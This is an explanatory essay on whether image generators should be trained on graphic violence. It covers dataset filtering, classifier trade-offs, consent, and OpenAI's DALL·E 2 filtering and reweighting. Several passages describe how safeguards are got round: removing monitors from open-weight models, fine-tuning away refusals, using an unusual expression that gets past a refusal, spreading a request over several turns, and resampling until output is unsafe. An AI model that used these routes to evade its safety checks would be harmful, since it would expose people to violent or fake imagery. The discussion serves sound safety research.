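# Should generative models be trained on images of gore, torture and degradation?

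## What it means to keep a model naive about graphic violence

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and some of those images show injury, torture or killing. Anyone who builds an image or video generator therefore has to decide whether to include such images in the training data.

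Graphic violence here means images that show injury, killing, torture or mutilation in detail. Gore is graphic violence that shows blood and damaged bodies. Degradation imagery shows a person being humiliated or treated as less than human, with or without an injury. A model is naive about a kind of content if its developer deliberately trained it without examples of that content. Developers usually do this by training-data filtering, which means removing those examples from the training set before the model learns from it.

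One position is that developers should leave the images out, because a model that has never seen a mutilated body should be worse at depicting one. Another is that they should keep them, because a more diverse training set may give the model a better knowledge of the visual world. On a third view, developers should keep the images and rely on alignment, meaning later training that steers the model away from harmful output, as the main guardrail. (A guardrail is any measure added after the main round of training to stop harmful output.)

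### How a text-to-image model is made

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the process fairly fully for one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The Qwen team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, collected billions of image-text pairs. Some captions came from the web pages and others from a captioning model, which describes an image in more detail than most web pages do. The team then filtered the pairs in seven stages. The first stage removed broken files, very small images, duplicates, and sexual, violent or otherwise offensive material. Most of the later filters targeted problems such as blur, bad captions and watermarks.

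The model needs a text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image generator. The Qwen team used an existing vision-language model and froze it, so that training the generator did not change it. Such an encoder has already learned from separate data, so removing violent images from the generator's training set does not change anything the encoder has learned about violence.

The generator itself learns to turn noise into images. For each training image, the software compresses the image into an array of numbers x₀, draws random noise x₁ of the same size, and mixes the two:

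x_t = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the image at t = 1, and the direction from noise to image is x₀ − x₁. The generator receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoder's numbers h for the caption, and it outputs an estimate v(x_t, t, h) of that direction. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to minimize the average squared error ‖v(x_t, t, h) − (x₀ − x₁)‖² over the training pairs. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from fresh noise and changes it step by step in the direction it estimates.

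Training averages the influence of many images on a model's parameters, and filtering changes which images contribute. A captioned photograph of a wound shifts the parameters slightly towards depicting wounds when a prompt mentions them. Removing the photograph before training prevents that shift. The model may still be able to depict a wound by combining things it learned from other pictures, so filtering does not guarantee that it lacks the ability.

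After this main round, called pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The Qwen team selected clear, bright, detailed photographs for this stage. Annotators then picked the best and worst of several images the model had made from the same prompt, and the team trained the model towards the preferred ones. Many recent developers also train on millions of curated images between pretraining and fine-tuning, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

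Whether a filter keeps a model naive depends on which of these stages it covers. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports rejecting images with "severe violence or gore" from a fine-tuning set of about 650,000 images. Its data section describes no such rejection for the 450 million image-text pairs used in pretraining. If those pairs included gore, the resulting model is not naive about it, even if the fine-tuning set contained none.

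Refusing a request is different from keeping a model naive because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In the system OpenAI described for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a separate monitoring model checks both the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI described similar input and output blocking for version 2.5 in September 2026. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep these checks in place, but users of an open-weight model can run it without them. For this reason, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, regard measures taken during training as more durable for open-weight releases.

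### Gore, torture and degradation

A developer who wants to filter out graphic violence has to specify what counts as graphic violence, normally with a safety taxonomy, which is a list of categories with rules for each. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024) provides such a taxonomy, along with a family of safety classifiers of the same name, which are models that label an image or text safe or unsafe. Its nine categories include violence, harm or cruelty; hate, humiliation and harassment; self-harm; animal cruelty; and disasters or emergencies. Each category lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain.

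Gore has no category of its own. A picture of a damaged body could fall under violence, self-harm, animal cruelty or disasters, depending on the cause of the damage. Torture fits the violence category fairly well, since its rules prohibit showing people engaging in violence. Degradation is harder to place, because the humiliation rule covers content that demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion, gender or disability. A picture of guards humiliating a prisoner for their own amusement does not obviously meet that description, and if nobody is hurt, it may not count as violence either.

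Helff and colleagues' rules also allow educational content about violence and discussion of historical atrocities, so the same photograph might pass in one setting and fail in another. Users can move items between the permitted and prohibited lists.

Other taxonomies divide violent content differently. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), which presents a Meta classifier, puts unlawful violence against people and animals in one category and self-harm in another. Its violence category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes. That rule is sensible for a chatbot but may not cover an image of a corpse, which does not by itself encourage violence. The SeFi-Image team recorded violence and gore as separate attributes and rejected only severe cases.

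Some filters don't screen for violence at all. Helff and colleagues tested two NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers and found balanced accuracy of 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing. They recognised nudity and pornography but classified nearly everything else as safe. Readers can therefore learn little about gore from a developer's statement that it applied an NSFW filter, unless the developer also specifies what the filter covers, as the Qwen team did.

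Humiliation is harder to filter than injury because it depends on the relation between the people in a picture, which is sometimes apparent only from the caption. A deep wound looks like a wound whoever has it and wherever it is, but a man on his knees might be praying or proposing marriage, or he might be there because armed men ordered him down and are laughing at him. Friedrich and colleagues draw a similar distinction between categories that require specific visual knowledge, such as what a wound looks like, and categories that depend on interpreting a scene. They offer as a possible explanation that the text encoder may matter more than the training images for the second kind. Removing degradation imagery could plausibly leave a model with most of what it needs to depict degradation, because kneeling men and laughing crowds are common in harmless pictures.

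### How violent images enter web-scale datasets

Violent images can end up in a dataset without anyone selecting them. LAION-400M, a public dataset from 2021, consists of images and their alt-text (the description a web page attaches to an image) from random pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. Its makers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and dropped pairs with a similarity below 0.3, which left about 414 million. An accurately described photograph of a killing easily passes this filter.

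Users of a search tool for the dataset soon complained that violent and pornographic images kept turning up, even for queries that seemed benign. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, later documented some of this material. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports an audit of a much larger successor by its own makers, who ran a classifier for potentially inappropriate images over the data and listed the concepts that appeared most often among the flagged images. The list included weapons, violence, terror and murder, but also zombies and Halloween costumes, and the makers warned that the classifier could also flag images from films, games and comics.

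Dataset makers have become more careful since those audits. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of more than 100 million images, used only a vetted version of the LAION data, which excluded 1.29 million images. It then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers had flagged. Together, the two steps removed 2.1% of the pool. A manual check of images similar to known unsafe ones found no others.

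Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless found more unsafe images when they ran four safety classifiers over 1.5 million real photographs from MONET. Each classifier flagged between 0.94% and 3.38% of the photographs, and 6.1% were flagged by at least one. Some of these will be false alarms, and the figures cover nudity, weapons and other categories as well as violence. Still, it seems a dataset can pass one careful filter and contain many images that another would remove.

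Violence is usually a minor part of what classifiers flag. In a different set of 7.94 million training images, LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000, or 1.2%. Of those, 37.5% were flagged for weapons or substance abuse, 27.9% for nudity, 14.3% for violence (roughly 0.17% of the whole set) and 3.2% for hate and humiliation. The images in this set came from other image generators, so the mix on the open web could well be different.

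### What a filter misses and what it throws away

No team can look at billions of images, so developers use a classifier to sort them. The classifier scores each image, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. The filter's recall is the share of violent images it catches, and its precision is the share of removed images that were violent.

In a hypothetical dataset of one million images, 10,000 (1%) are violent, and the developer is considering two thresholds for the same classifier.

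| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violent images removed | 9,800 | 7,000 |
| Violent images missed | 200 | 3,000 |
| Harmless images lost | 39,200 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 98% | 70% |
| Precision | 20% | 87.5% |

With the low threshold, four out of five removed images are harmless. The classifier wrongly flags only about 4% of harmless images, but harmless images outnumber violent ones by 99 to 1, so even this small error rate removes many of them. With the high threshold, the developer keeps nearly all the harmless images but also keeps 3,000 violent ones.

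How strict a filter should be depends on whether it is worse to keep a violent image or to remove a harmless one. When OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2 in 2022, it accepted losing more harmless images in order to miss fewer violent ones, reasoning that a developer can teach a model more later but will struggle to make it forget. The MONET rule, which removes an image if any one classifier flags it, makes the same trade-off. The harmless images lost are probably those that resemble violence, as the Halloween costumes in the LAION-5B audit suggest, so a strict filter may remove many images of subjects that border on it.

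Real classifiers vary widely in performance. Helff and colleagues compared several on 824 human-labelled images. The larger LlavaGuard model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had a recall of 56% and a precision of 81%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision had perfect precision but a recall below 1%, because it flagged almost nothing. The comparison favours LlavaGuard, whose developers wrote the policy and built the test set. The precision figures also would not hold for a web collection in which almost all images are harmless, because a large share of the test images were unsafe.

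A more recent test gives less reason for confidence. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated images they considered harmful. Google's ShieldGemma 2 classifier rated as safe 48.8% of the images marked violent or graphic, even though it detected violent imagery better than any other category. The figure is only a rough guide to how the classifier would perform on web photographs, because the images were generated and the participants' idea of harm may not match Google's.

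A contamination rate is the share of training images that a safety classifier flags as unsafe, so it depends on the classifier as much as on the data. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers over the same 7.94 million images and got rates of 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8%. Once a developer has removed everything a classifier flags, the contamination rate by that classifier is zero. Both datasets in the table above would then have a rate of zero, although one still holds 200 violent images and the other 3,000.

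### What a model can produce and what it tends to produce

A model's capability is what it can produce under some prompt, with enough attempts, while its tendency is how often it produces something under a given set of prompts. A model might be able to render a realistic execution but almost never do so for ordinary users. Filtering the training data is mainly an attempt to limit capability, although it also lowers tendency if it works. Training a model to avoid producing violent images mainly changes tendency, and the model may still be able to produce them.

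Tendency is usually measured by the unsafe-output rate, which is the share of images generated from a stated set of prompts that a judge flags as unsafe. A judge is a safety classifier applied to a generator's output. Capability is harder to measure because one success demonstrates it, but no number of failures rules it out.

A model that gives a safe image for a prompt may give an unsafe one on the next attempt, because each image starts from different random noise. Friedrich and colleagues took a model trained only on images that LlavaGuard had rated safe and gave it 256 prompts, 16 times each, from a test set in which nine prompts in ten were meant to elicit unsafe images of various kinds. About 15.6% of the resulting images were unsafe. However, 40% of the prompts gave an unsafe image on some attempts and a safe one on others, and 2% gave an unsafe image every time. Someone willing to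 try each prompt 16 times would therefore have obtained an unsafe image from about 42% of the prompts, far more than the rate per image suggests.

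## The arguments for leaving such images out and for keeping them in

The main argument for leaving graphic violence out of the training data concerns misuse. Some people will want to use an image generator to do harm, for instance by faking a photograph of a real person's murder or of a massacre that never happened. If leaving the images out makes the model unable to depict such things, developers can prevent some of this harm before anyone uses the model.

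Leaving such images out matters more for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own generator can tighten its checks when something goes wrong, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control after release. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, makes this argument about text models. It objects that developers have mostly borrowed safeguards designed for hosted models, and that users can easily undo these safeguards by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. It concludes that the first step should be to remove worrying material before training.

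Recalling a released model is close to impossible. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in the dataset LAION-5B and wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator (Fortune, 2023). That would have made the model harder to find but would not have deleted the copies people already had.

One reply is that a model trained without violent images may still piece violence together from harmless ones, which Friedrich and colleagues suspect is why their models kept producing unsafe images even after strict filtering. Another is that one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival open-weight model can produce the same images. Real photographs of violence are also easy to find, so a generator mostly adds the ability to show particular people or invented events. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images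 2.5 System Card* names more convincing fakes of real people, places and events as a new risk of that model.

Some misuse may not require gore. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, collected 215 items that a single pro-Islamic State user made with AI and posted across several platforms. The count covers AI content of every kind, so it is evidence that extremists use generators, but not that they use them to depict killing.

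### Adding content later and removing it later

OpenAI's reason for filtering strictly, that content is easier to add later than to remove, is an argument about what to do when unsure. Let p be the probability that the developer will eventually want the model to have learned from violent images, a the cost of adding them later, and r the cost of removing their influence later. Leaving them out has an expected cost of p·a, and including them has an expected cost of (1 − p)·r. Leaving them out is therefore cheaper whenever

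p < r / (a + r).

If removing the images costs four times as much as adding them, the developer should leave them out unless it is more than 80% sure it will want them.

There is some reason to think that removing violent concepts from a trained model does it a lot of harm. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that single units in a network often contribute to several unrelated concepts, so deleting one concept can damage others, and the risk grows with the number of concepts to delete. It is less clear that leaving violent images out at first and adding them later does little harm. If these images help a model learn general things about the visual world early in training, a short round of fine-tuning at the end may not provide the same benefit.

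The argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from misuse. If a developer can easily teach a filtered model to depict gore, then anyone who downloads the model may be able to do so too. Both arguments can still hold if the developer has much more data, money and skill than the people it is worried about. It probably has that advantage over a bored teenager, but it is less clear that it has it over an organised group.

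OpenAI also worried that a model trained on violent images might produce them for people who had asked for something innocent. A child who asked for a picture of soldiers, for example, might get one of mutilated soldiers. Friedrich and colleagues found no sign of this. About 1% of the pictures made from harmless prompts were unsafe, whatever the share of unsafe training images. But they used only 1,000 harmless prompts, too few to reveal an increase of one picture in ten thousand, which could still matter for a product with millions of users. A company that hosts its model can catch such pictures by checking the output, so the worry is more serious for models that people run themselves.

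### The people in the pictures and the people who sort them

Someone filmed during torture or execution has not consented to the filming, let alone to a company's use of the footage to train a product. Perpetrators often film to humiliate the victim or frighten others, and wider use of the footage may extend that harm. If using a person's image this way requires either consent or a very strong reason, and a better image generator is not a strong enough reason, developers should leave the footage out. This objection would apply even if the footage had no effect on the model's output, so a developer could not answer it by training on the footage and editing the model afterwards.

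Vice's *ISIS Executions and Non-Consensual Porn Are Powering AI Art* reported in 2022 that a search of LAION-5B immediately turned up photographs of Islamic State executions. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, could not say whether the model had learned from them. Both Stability AI and Google referred the reporters to LAION, which pointed to Common Crawl, the web archive it had drawn on. LAION had a form for requesting removal, but the people killed could not use it, and LAION said it had no control over old releases that were still circulating. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* described a related case of a patient whose image was in the data without consent. MONET's makers have since removed far more unsafe material, but classifiers for unsafe content do not detect whether anyone agreed to an image's use.

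One objection to the consent argument is that hardly anyone whose photograph is on the web agreed to help train an image generator, so a strict consent rule would remove almost all photographs of people from the dataset. A defender can answer that using a holiday snapshot without permission is a much smaller wrong than using a film of a murder. That seems right, but the argument then applies only to images of real victims and gives no reason to remove paintings, film stills or pictures of special-effects make-up. A classifier may also be unable to distinguish a realistic film still from an image of a real killing.

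People who label violent images may find the work distressing or worse, and a developer that trains on such images may need people to check the captions and rate the results. This could be a reason to leave the images out, but filtering them out also requires labels. To build its filters for DALL·E 2, OpenAI began with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and then asked people to label more. In one part of this process, it set the classifier to flag far too many images, so most of those its labellers saw were harmless. In another, it looked for images similar to violent ones that the classifier tended to miss, which presumably exposed the labellers to more violence. OpenAI did not say how many violent images they saw.

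Viewing every image in LAION-5B for one second each would take one person 781 years of full-time work, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on training data. People therefore label only a sample to train a filtering classifier, which other developers can reuse. Aligning a model that has learned to depict gore may require people to judge violent outputs again for each new model. Filtering with an existing classifier probably exposes workers to less violent material, though it is hard to know how much less without figures from developers.

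### What a model might lose

The main argument for keeping the images is that a model learns many things from each picture. Rajan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a firearm, which also contains information about lighting, shadows, camera angles and how objects interact. If learning from that photograph also improves the model's harmless pictures, an effect called transfer, then deleting it makes those pictures slightly worse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing toxic text similarly reduces diversity and leaves a language model with a less complete representation of the world.

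How much a model loses when such images are left out depends on whether it could learn the same things from other images. Rajan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy set of handwritten digits in which only 5 to 9 ever appear in thick strokes, so deleting those digits also deletes every example of a thick stroke. A model can learn about lighting without gore, since it can learn the same thing from millions of harmless photographs. Leaving gore out is more likely to limit what it learns about anatomy, because images of injuries show what lies under the skin and how a limp body falls, although surgical photographs and pictures of sleeping people might supply some of that.

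Violent images were also rare in Friedrich and colleagues' training data, and filtering out everything unsafe caused no measurable loss of quality. Rajan and colleagues did measure a loss, but they had removed most of their dataset's categories. It would be surprising if removing a fraction of a percent of the data did comparable damage, unless the model learned something quite specific from the lost images.

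Rajan and colleagues propose a compromise. They train on everything but direct what the model learns specifically about unwanted concepts into a separate part of the network, which the developer removes before use. If this works, the model can no longer depict a gun, for example, but keeps what it learned about lighting from pictures of guns. The method could also protect an open-weight model, provided the developer never releases the removed part. It would not help the people in the pictures, because their images would still be used for training.

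### Recognising violence

Some systems have to recognise graphic violence, such as moderation tools and chatbots that describe photographs to blind people. They learn from examples, so removing violent images from every dataset would make them worse at this. Christoph Schuhmann, who led the group behind the LAION data, told Vice in 2022 that unsafe images are very valuable for building detectors, but insisted that developers should train image generators only on filtered subsets.

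Those two views are compatible, because a developer can train a separate classifier on the violent images and keep them away from the generator. Excluding the images relies on such classifiers, which have to learn what gore looks like. The need to recognize gore is therefore a good reason to preserve violent images under restricted access, but not to train a stand-alone generator on them.

When one model both interprets and makes pictures, its developer could train it to describe violent images without training it to produce them. But the two tasks share parameters, so some of what the model learns by describing wounds might help it draw them.

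### Who needs pictures of injury

War reporters, doctors, forensic investigators, historians, painters and film-makers all work with images of violence, and a model trained without such images may work poorly for them. If their needs are legitimate and substantial, this is a drawback of leaving the images out.

Some of these groups would lose much more than others if such images were left out. Reporters and forensic investigators need records of what happened, and a generated picture isn't a record of anything. AI could help them search and sort real photographs, but for that it needs to recognise images, not generate them. Historians might want a reconstruction of a battle, although realistic fakes of a documented atrocity could also help people who deny it happened. Medical teachers could use pictures of rare injuries, but only if they are anatomically correct, and a model may not learn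 that reliably from web photographs. A specialist developer could fine-tune a naive model on clinical photographs that patients had agreed to share.

Art is a stronger case for inclusion. European painting is full of martyrdoms and battles, and a strict filter might remove many of them. Horror films depict gore without hurting anyone, and their makers have begun to use generators. Welch (2026) reported one such film in *Eli Roth Confirms 'Ice Cream Man' Contains Generative AI*. According to The A.V. Club's *Eli Roth confirms Ice Cream Man has a sprinkling of AI*, Roth, the director, said AI was used in a very small portion of a few scenes. He also said that being distasteful is part of the point of horror. The film is not evidence that horror directors want generators for gore, because Roth did not specify which scenes used AI, and the sequence he had to correct himself about was an imitation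 of a 1929 cartoon.

Film-makers have long used make-up and digital effects to depict gore, and a studio could commission its own fine-tuned model. Someone making a horror film at home for very little money has fewer alternatives and would lose more if such images were left out of training data.

Filters also delete harmless images, so people with no interest in violence may lose something too. OpenAI's filters removed roughly 5% of DALL·E 2's dataset, and most of the removed images broke none of its rules. The filters, which also covered sexual content, removed a larger share of the captions containing "woman" than of those containing "man". A violence filter might similarly remove much of what a dataset contains about a country at war, including its streets and food. OpenAI corrected much of the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight, and a more precise classifier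 would delete fewer harmless images. These losses are a good argument against crude filters, but they don't show that a model benefits from gore.

### Judging the request instead of filtering the data

Those who favor relying on alignment can point out that the same picture may be harmful or harmless depending on its use. A realistic picture of a head wound could go into a first-aid manual or into a threat against a witness. People filtering training data cannot know how a model's images will be used, because nobody has requested them yet. A safeguard applied to each request can at least take its wording and context into account. If the harm comes from use, and such safeguards detect harmful uses well enough, developers can keep the images in the training data and have the model refuse harmful requests.

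Li and colleagues offer the closest research argument for this position, although they write about toxic text. They start from evidence that alignment methods bypass what a model has learned about toxic language without erasing it. OpenAI took the difficulty of forgetting as a reason to filter strictly, but Li and colleagues argue that if later training cannot eliminate the knowledge, it may be better for the model to learn it thoroughly, so that it can detect toxicity in its own output. They note that people often say toxic things because they don't realise how their words will come across.

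They also expect a technical benefit. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share some of the same space. A concept with few training examples tends to overlap more with others, so suppressing it disturbs them too. More examples should make its representation more distinct, and so easier to suppress without disturbing the others. Their experiments with a small language model supported this up to a point.

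A model might need knowledge of violence to avoid it. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes an older project in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a text model continue action stories without anyone getting hurt. Redwood planned to train the model on violent stories first. A model that has to save a character from a gunshot needs some representation of what a gunshot does.

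This may not carry over to pictures. A language model needs to represent danger to avoid it in its writing, but an image generator can draw a healthy face without being trained on damaged ones.

### The comparison with a person who knows of atrocities

One argument for keeping such images in is that an AI system would not necessarily be safer for never having seen an atrocity. Historians of genocide and judges at war-crimes trials know a great deal about atrocities, but hardly any of them commit one, and few people would think a historian safer if she knew less about massacres.

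The comparison with a historian is a fair objection to the idea that knowledge of evil is itself dangerous, but it is a weaker argument for training an image generator on gore. The historian's values and her understanding of what people are asking her to do keep her from doing harm. If a stranger wanted a forged photograph of a massacre, she could ask why and refuse. A stand-alone generator turns a prompt into a picture without weighing the purpose of the request. Its knowledge of wounds is largely an ability to draw them, which most historians lack.

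People also learn about atrocities differently from generative models. Most people who know that torture is wrong have never watched it. They heard or read about it, usually from someone who made clear that it was wrong, whereas a web caption may only state what a photograph shows. The human case therefore supports teaching a system about violence, but it does little to show that the teaching must involve pictures. A language model could learn about torture from books while the image generator connected to it was trained on no pictures of torture.

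The "alignment" of a stand-alone generator consists largely of other models placed around it. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and content policies, checks inputs and finished pictures. The generator draws more or less whatever it is asked to, and the monitor decides which requests reach it and which pictures are released. In OpenAI's own tests, few violent pictures got past the monitor. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight generator can run it without one.

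### When one system both writes and draws

The comparison with a person is more apt when a language model and an image generator are parts of one system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described image generation as built into the language model, so that it could use all of the model's knowledge. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reported that the 2026 version reasons before it generates an image and can search the web while doing so. Such a system might determine that a request for a news photograph of a massacre refers to an event that never happened, and decline it.

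Even when one model handles both text and images, what it can describe does not necessarily determine what it can draw. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, and the descriptions failed 45%. They then trained two open-weight models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair and eyes fairly reliably but did little better than guessing when asked to describe them in words, even though the training had changed only the language-model part, which handles both tasks.

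Aerni and colleagues then tested a safeguard, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They used text to train one of the models to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89% of requests in ordinary words but only 24% of those that used an unusual expression it had learned for the same thing, and it could still draw the pictures. A person who could paint something would normally recognise it under another name. The test used one fairly small model and a simple safeguard, and the results varied a lot between training runs, so larger systems may do better. The researchers suggest letting models visualise a concept while they reason about it.

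Richer context also creates new ways for models to fail. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test of 15 unified models, found substantial weaknesses in all the open-source models and higher failure rates in the two proprietary models when a request combined several images or developed over several turns. A model can only assemble the pieces into something harmful if it understands how they fit together, so better understanding without better judgement could make the problem worse.

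The case for relying on judgement therefore looks strongest for a unified system that a company hosts and monitors. In an open-weight release, users can change the parameters that hold both the judgement and the drawing ability, so they could train away the model's judgement and keep its ability to draw, which nobody can do to a human historian.

### Factual claims behind the arguments

The argument from consent rests on a moral judgement about how to treat the people in the pictures, so no experiment on a model could settle it. Most of the other arguments depend partly on claims that researchers can test.

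| Claim | Result that would count for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that has seen no graphic violence is worse at depicting it | Two models differ only in their training data, and the naive one has a lower unsafe-output rate for violence | Both models depict violence equally well |
| The capability stays absent after release | Restoring it takes a lot of data, money or skill | A little fine-tuning restores it |
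| Removing content after training is difficult | The content returns under new wording or further training, or the removal damages other abilities | The removal survives determined attempts to reverse it and leaves other abilities intact |
| Violent training images lead to violent pictures that nobody asked for | Harmless prompts give more violent pictures as the share of violent training images rises | The rate stays the same, even in tests large enough to detect rare cases |
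| Violent images teach a model useful things that other images don't | A naive model draws anatomy or other harmless subjects worse than a model trained on equally many images that include violence | The two models draw harmless subjects equally well |
| A generator has to learn from violent images for the system to recognise violence | A unified model recognises violence clearly better than any separate classifier | A separate classifier does as well, and the generator remains naive |
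| Filters remove many harmless images | People who check a sample of the removed images find that most are harmless, or that some subjects suffer much more than others | Most of the removed images show graphic violence |
| Learning from violent images makes a model easier to align | After identical alignment, the model that has seen violence produces less of it than the naive one | The model that has seen violence still produces more |
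| A unified system applies its understanding of language to what it draws | It refuses harmful requests however users word them or spread them over several images | It refuses the usual wording but draws the same thing under another description |

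## What developers have filtered, and what they reported

Companies that train image generators are in the best position to find out how filtering the training data affects the models. In 2022 OpenAI described in some detail how it had filtered graphic violence and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, and how a filtered model compared with an unfiltered one. DALL·E 2 and these results are long out of date, but the account is still useful because developers' more recent documents usually cover the filter in a sentence or two.

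### How OpenAI built the filter

OpenAI first specified which images it wanted to detect. It started with a few hundred examples per category, too few to train an accurate classifier, so it improved the classifier through active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next.

One round of labelling targeted false positives, meaning harmless images that the classifier flagged. People labelled the images it flagged at a deliberately low threshold. Their corrections might teach the classifier, for example, to tell tomato sauce from blood.

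That round could not reveal violent images that the classifier rated as safe, since nobody looked at them. To find these, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and checked each version on labelled images it had not been trained on. OpenAI then searched its hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for ones similar to the violent images these versions tended to miss, and had people label them. If the classifier kept missing injuries in old black-and-white photographs, for instance, a single labelled example could lead to many others. But because the search started from known mistakes, it could have missed a type of violence with no example in the labelled set.

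Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. This removed roughly 5% of the images. Most of those were within OpenAI's rules, so the violent and sexual ones removed must have made up less than 2.5% of the dataset. OpenAI did not say how many of those were violent, or how many violent images the finished classifier missed.

### A filtered and an unfiltered model

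To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When OpenAI prompted both for graphic or explicit images, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less of that content.

This was a good test, because the two versions differed only in their data, but OpenAI did not report how many prompts it used, who or what judged the images, or how large the difference was. It also grouped violent and sexual images together, so most of the effect could have come from the sexual ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* reported that the filtered model generated "significantly less" such content, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

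In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023), Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google describe a generator trained on data from which they had removed sexually explicit and violent images, as far as automatic labelling allowed. They generated 1,132 images from prompts that asked for violence, and a classifier scored each image for violence from 0 to 1. Few scored high, which the researchers attributed to the filtering. They may be right, but they report no comparison with an unfiltered model, so the low scores could also mean that the generator followed such prompts badly or that the classifier missed violence in the images. Google's later ShieldGemma 2 classifier often missed violence in generated images, so a classifier failure is plausible here too.

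Both results date from before 2025. Friedrich and colleagues have since measured how often models trained on different shares of unsafe images produce unsafe output.

The GLIDE test also did not show whether filtering made the harmless pictures worse. OpenAI did check this when it removed near-duplicate images, which made up almost a quarter of its training data. It removed them because its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images, mostly simple graphics with many near-duplicates. People who compared models trained with and without the near-duplicates slightly preferred the one trained without them, and OpenAI no longer found copied images. Deduplication may also matter for photographs of real killings, because the notorious ones circulate in many versions and a model might otherwise memorise one. OpenAI reported no similar comparison of picture quality for the violence and sex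 filters.

### How filtering changed the proportions

Filtering GLIDE's training data had a side effect that OpenAI did not expect. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men. OpenAI suggested that its data might show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. Either would make the filter remove more images of women than of men.

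OpenAI compared how often words appeared in captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

These figures cover both filters together, and OpenAI's explanation is about sexual images. A filter for violence alone might have the opposite effect. In tests by Hao and colleagues, images from sexual prompts leaned towards women, while images from violent prompts leaned towards men, more strongly than images from prompts that specified no gender. If web photographs of violence also show mostly men, which seems likely for images of war, a violence filter would mainly remove images of men.

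### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence on training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset with equal numbers of each. If the dataset started with 1,000 of each, 500 cats and 250 dogs would remain, and the model would probably generate too many cats. Multiplying the training error for each dog by 2 has the same effect as showing each dog twice, so the two animals count equally again.

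In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which kinds of image need more weight. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. For an image x, the weight is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the probability for the filtered one is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like this one are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one left after filtering counts four times.

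The formula also works for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. The weight for cats is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, and the 250 dogs have the same total weight as the 500 cats, 375.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories and not the exact rule the filter had applied. A classifier that had learned the exact rule would have given every image that survived the filter the same weight, because all of those images are in both datasets, and the proportions would not have changed.

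OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The caption counts also improved. Both "man" and "woman" ended within 1% of their original frequency, and the gap between their reductions shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. OpenAI's post is inconsistent about which word had which reduction. It first gives the 14% reduction to "woman", but later says the reductions for "man" and "woman" went from 14% and 6% to 1% and –1%. The earlier statement is probably correct, since it fits the CEO example and OpenAI's explanation, and OpenAI seems to have swapped the words in the later sentence. In that case, "woman" ended 1% below its original frequency and "man" 1% above it. It is also possible that only the old figures are in the wrong order, in which case "man" ended 1% below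 and "woman" 1% above.

Reweighting cannot restore the content that the filter removed. Counting a photograph of a woman in an office four times adds no information about wounds. A model trained this way may regain a balanced picture of who works in offices while still lacking examples of graphic violence, which is what OpenAI wanted.

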